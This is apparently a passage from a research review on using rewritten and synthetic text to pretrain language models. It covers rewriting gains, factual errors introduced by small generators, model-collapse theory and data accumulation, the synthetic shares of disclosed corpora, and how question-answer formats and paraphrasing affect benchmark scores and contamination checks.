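Rewriting can also recover text that a filter would discard. In RePro's final selection, 63.5% of the rewrites came from pages that had failed the quality cutoff. When the generator was given only those pages, RePro kept 77% of its gain. Niklaus and colleagues found a similar effect with pages rated 0 or 1 out of 5 for educational value. A model trained on these pages alone scored 8.8. When tutorials rewritten from them replaced half of a corpus of highly rated pages, the score rose from 11.8 to 13.0. The quality of the source still mattered, since rewriting highly rated pages instead gave 14.3.

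The argument is therefore right about the raw stock of text but not about the usable stock. Yu and Xiong estimate that RePro makes good text go two to three times as far. If this held for the whole web, it would postpone Epoch AI's date for running out of text by about 9 to 15 months at 2.4-fold annual growth. But the estimate comes from a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and RePro's gain shrank from 14.5% at 400 million parameters to 3.7% at 2.8 billion, though the smallest model also trained on more tokens per parameter. If large models tolerate low-quality text as well as Mohri and colleagues' experiments suggest, they have less to gain from cleaning it up.

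Researchers also disagree about whether paraphrasing helps larger models. Qin and colleagues found that the value of a paraphrased token falls as models grow and as a developer adds more paraphrases. Roberts and colleagues take this law to imply that paraphrasing stops helping above 7 billion parameters, and cite their 22-billion-parameter model as evidence against it. But that model had plenty of new text, and much of its gain came from subjects its original text barely covered. The result for ordinary web pages is consistent with Qin's law.

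Rewrites can also lose facts or add false ones. When Yu and Xiong had a 1B generator with no special training turn pages into questions and answers, only 34.8% of the outputs were faithful to the source, and 57% contained wrong or unsupported answers. Training the generator to stay close to its source raised the faithful share to 96.1%. A developer who uses a small generator without such training may introduce errors into correct text.

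### Model collapse

In the experiments above, each rewrite is only one step away from a real page. Errors can build up if developers keep training each new model on the output of the previous one. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues described this problem in *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Nature, 2024). *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines model collapse as a decline in performance as developers train successive models on more and more generated data.

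When each model trains on text written by the previous one, rare information disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents, and each model writes 10,000 documents to train the next. Even if every model reproduced the frequencies in its training text perfectly, chance alone would leave the fact out of the next training set 37% of the time, and no later model could recover it. The probability that the fact has disappeared rises to 53% after two generations and 73% after five. Real models also tend to favor common phrasing, which speeds up the loss.

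Each model also passes on its own mistakes. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proves a version of this for data that follows a bell curve. If every generation trains only on its predecessor's output, the expected distance from the original distribution is at least

1 − exp(−c × T²)

T is the number of generations, and c is larger when the data has more dimensions and smaller when each generation has more samples. A distance of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means they do not overlap. Because T is squared, doubling the number of generations raises this bound as much as quadrupling c.

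Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a series of language models, each on the previous model's output, and performance quickly degraded. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, object that the experiment involved fine-tuning for a single task, and that the theory describes simplified models, such as regressions. Neither is much like pretraining a model once on a mixture of real and synthetic text.

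The most important assumption behind model collapse is that each generation's output replaces the real data. A developer has no reason to delete the original corpus, so Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept the real data and added each generation's output to it. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) summarizes work from 2024 showing that the error stays below a fixed limit when data accumulates this way.

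Adding model-written text to the original corpus dilutes each model's mistakes. If each model adds as much text as the original corpus contained, the tenth addition is only one part in eleven of the total, so its mistakes have less influence than the first model's did. If the error added by generation T is proportional to 1/T², the total error never exceeds about 1.64 times the first generation's. If the new text replaces the old, every generation adds a full share of error, and the total grows without limit.

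Later papers disagree about how much real text is enough. *The Deterministic Horizon* finds that in the bell-curve model even 1% real data changes the outcome. But *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues of "strong" model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Using a larger model can make this worse.

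Strong collapse and the gains from rewriting can both be real, because synthetic text can add a small permanent error while greatly reducing a much larger one. A model limited by its supply of text would then benefit from synthetic text, and the permanent error would matter only once the other errors had become small. An 8B model at 15 trillion tokens gains very little from another doubling of new text, so even a tiny permanent error could cancel the gain.

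Kang and colleagues found that model-written text can help or hurt pretraining, based on more than a thousand models of 100 million to 3 billion parameters. Mixtures with about 30% rephrased text did best, and the team projected that they would reach a lower loss than new web text alone, even though the rephrased text used a narrower range of word sequences. Rephrased text on its own did worse than natural text. Textbook-style text written by models produced patterns like those of model collapse.

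Text can become too uniform after just one round of rewriting by a model. Niklaus and colleagues asked the Qwen 3 and SmolLM2 models to turn web pages into mathematical problems. In a sample of 1,000 outputs from each, Qwen 3 always followed the requested format, while only 68% of SmolLM2's outputs had complete solutions. But averaged over the team's four prompts, models trained on SmolLM2's text scored higher, at 16.6 against 14.5. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen 3 outputs began with the same word, while SmolLM2 used 1,897 different openings. The team concluded that variety mattered more than following the format. Mixing in original text restored some of this variety. Models trained on rewritten tutorials alone scored 12.3, while those trained on tutorials mixed with web pages scored 14.3.

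Rewritten text still draws on human writing as long as people wrote the source pages. Roberts and colleagues used only pages crawled before 2023 to make this more likely. This safeguard weakens as developers collect newer pages, since AI now writes many of them.

### How much of the disclosed corpora is synthetic

The clearest large example is Nemotron-CC, which adds about 2 trillion tokens of rephrased text to 4.4 trillion tokens of web text. Synthetic text makes up about 31% of the collection, close to the shares that Kang and Roberts found gave the lowest loss on web text.

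The share of synthetic text in pretraining is unknown for most finished models. Niklaus and colleagues report that several recent models, including Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens in pretraining, but Alibaba reported trillions for Qwen3. If that means at least 2 trillion, synthetic text made up at least 5% of Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens. Moonshot AI also used some rewritten text for Kimi K2.

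These models' scores don't isolate the contribution of synthetic text, for the same reason that they don't isolate the effect of token counts. The best evidence at large scale comes from companies that sell or release synthetic data. DatologyAI reports in *BeyondWeb* that the benefits of rewriting persist when models train on trillions of tokens. It also found that generators larger than about 3B parameters added little, and that a generator's benchmark scores poorly predicted how useful its rewrites were. Because DatologyAI's business is preparing training data, independent tests at this scale would be more convincing.

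### Text that resembles the test

Many synthetic documents consist of questions and answers, and so do many benchmarks. A model trained on such documents may score higher because it has learned the format, without knowing more or reasoning better. Niklaus and colleagues call this "benchmark-format alignment" and distinguish it from the general quality of training text.

Their results fit this concern. Models trained with pages rewritten as tables with a question and answer scored 18.7 points higher on SQuAD, a test of answering questions about a passage, than models trained on DCLM-Baseline. On HellaSwag, they scored lower, at 7.7 against 9.3. The best mixture for the benchmark average was 60% to 80% synthetic, about twice the share Kang and Roberts found best for predicting web text.

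Part of the gain comes from something other than learning the question format. Yu and Xiong fine-tuned their 1.1B models on FLAN, a large set of instruction examples that should teach every model how to answer test questions. Afterward, SynPro's lead over repetition had shrunk only from 4.1 to 3.7 points. SynPro and the methods of Kim and Roberts also lowered the loss on ordinary web pages, where knowing a question format is little help, but by less than one might expect from the benchmark scores.

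Rewriting can also disguise leaked test questions. Niklaus and colleagues searched for word sequences that also appear in benchmarks and found them in 735 documents per billion tokens of rewritten text, compared with 841 in the source pages. The rewritten text therefore seems to contain fewer exact copies, but the search would miss a leaked question if the generator kept the question and its answer but paraphrased away the matching words.
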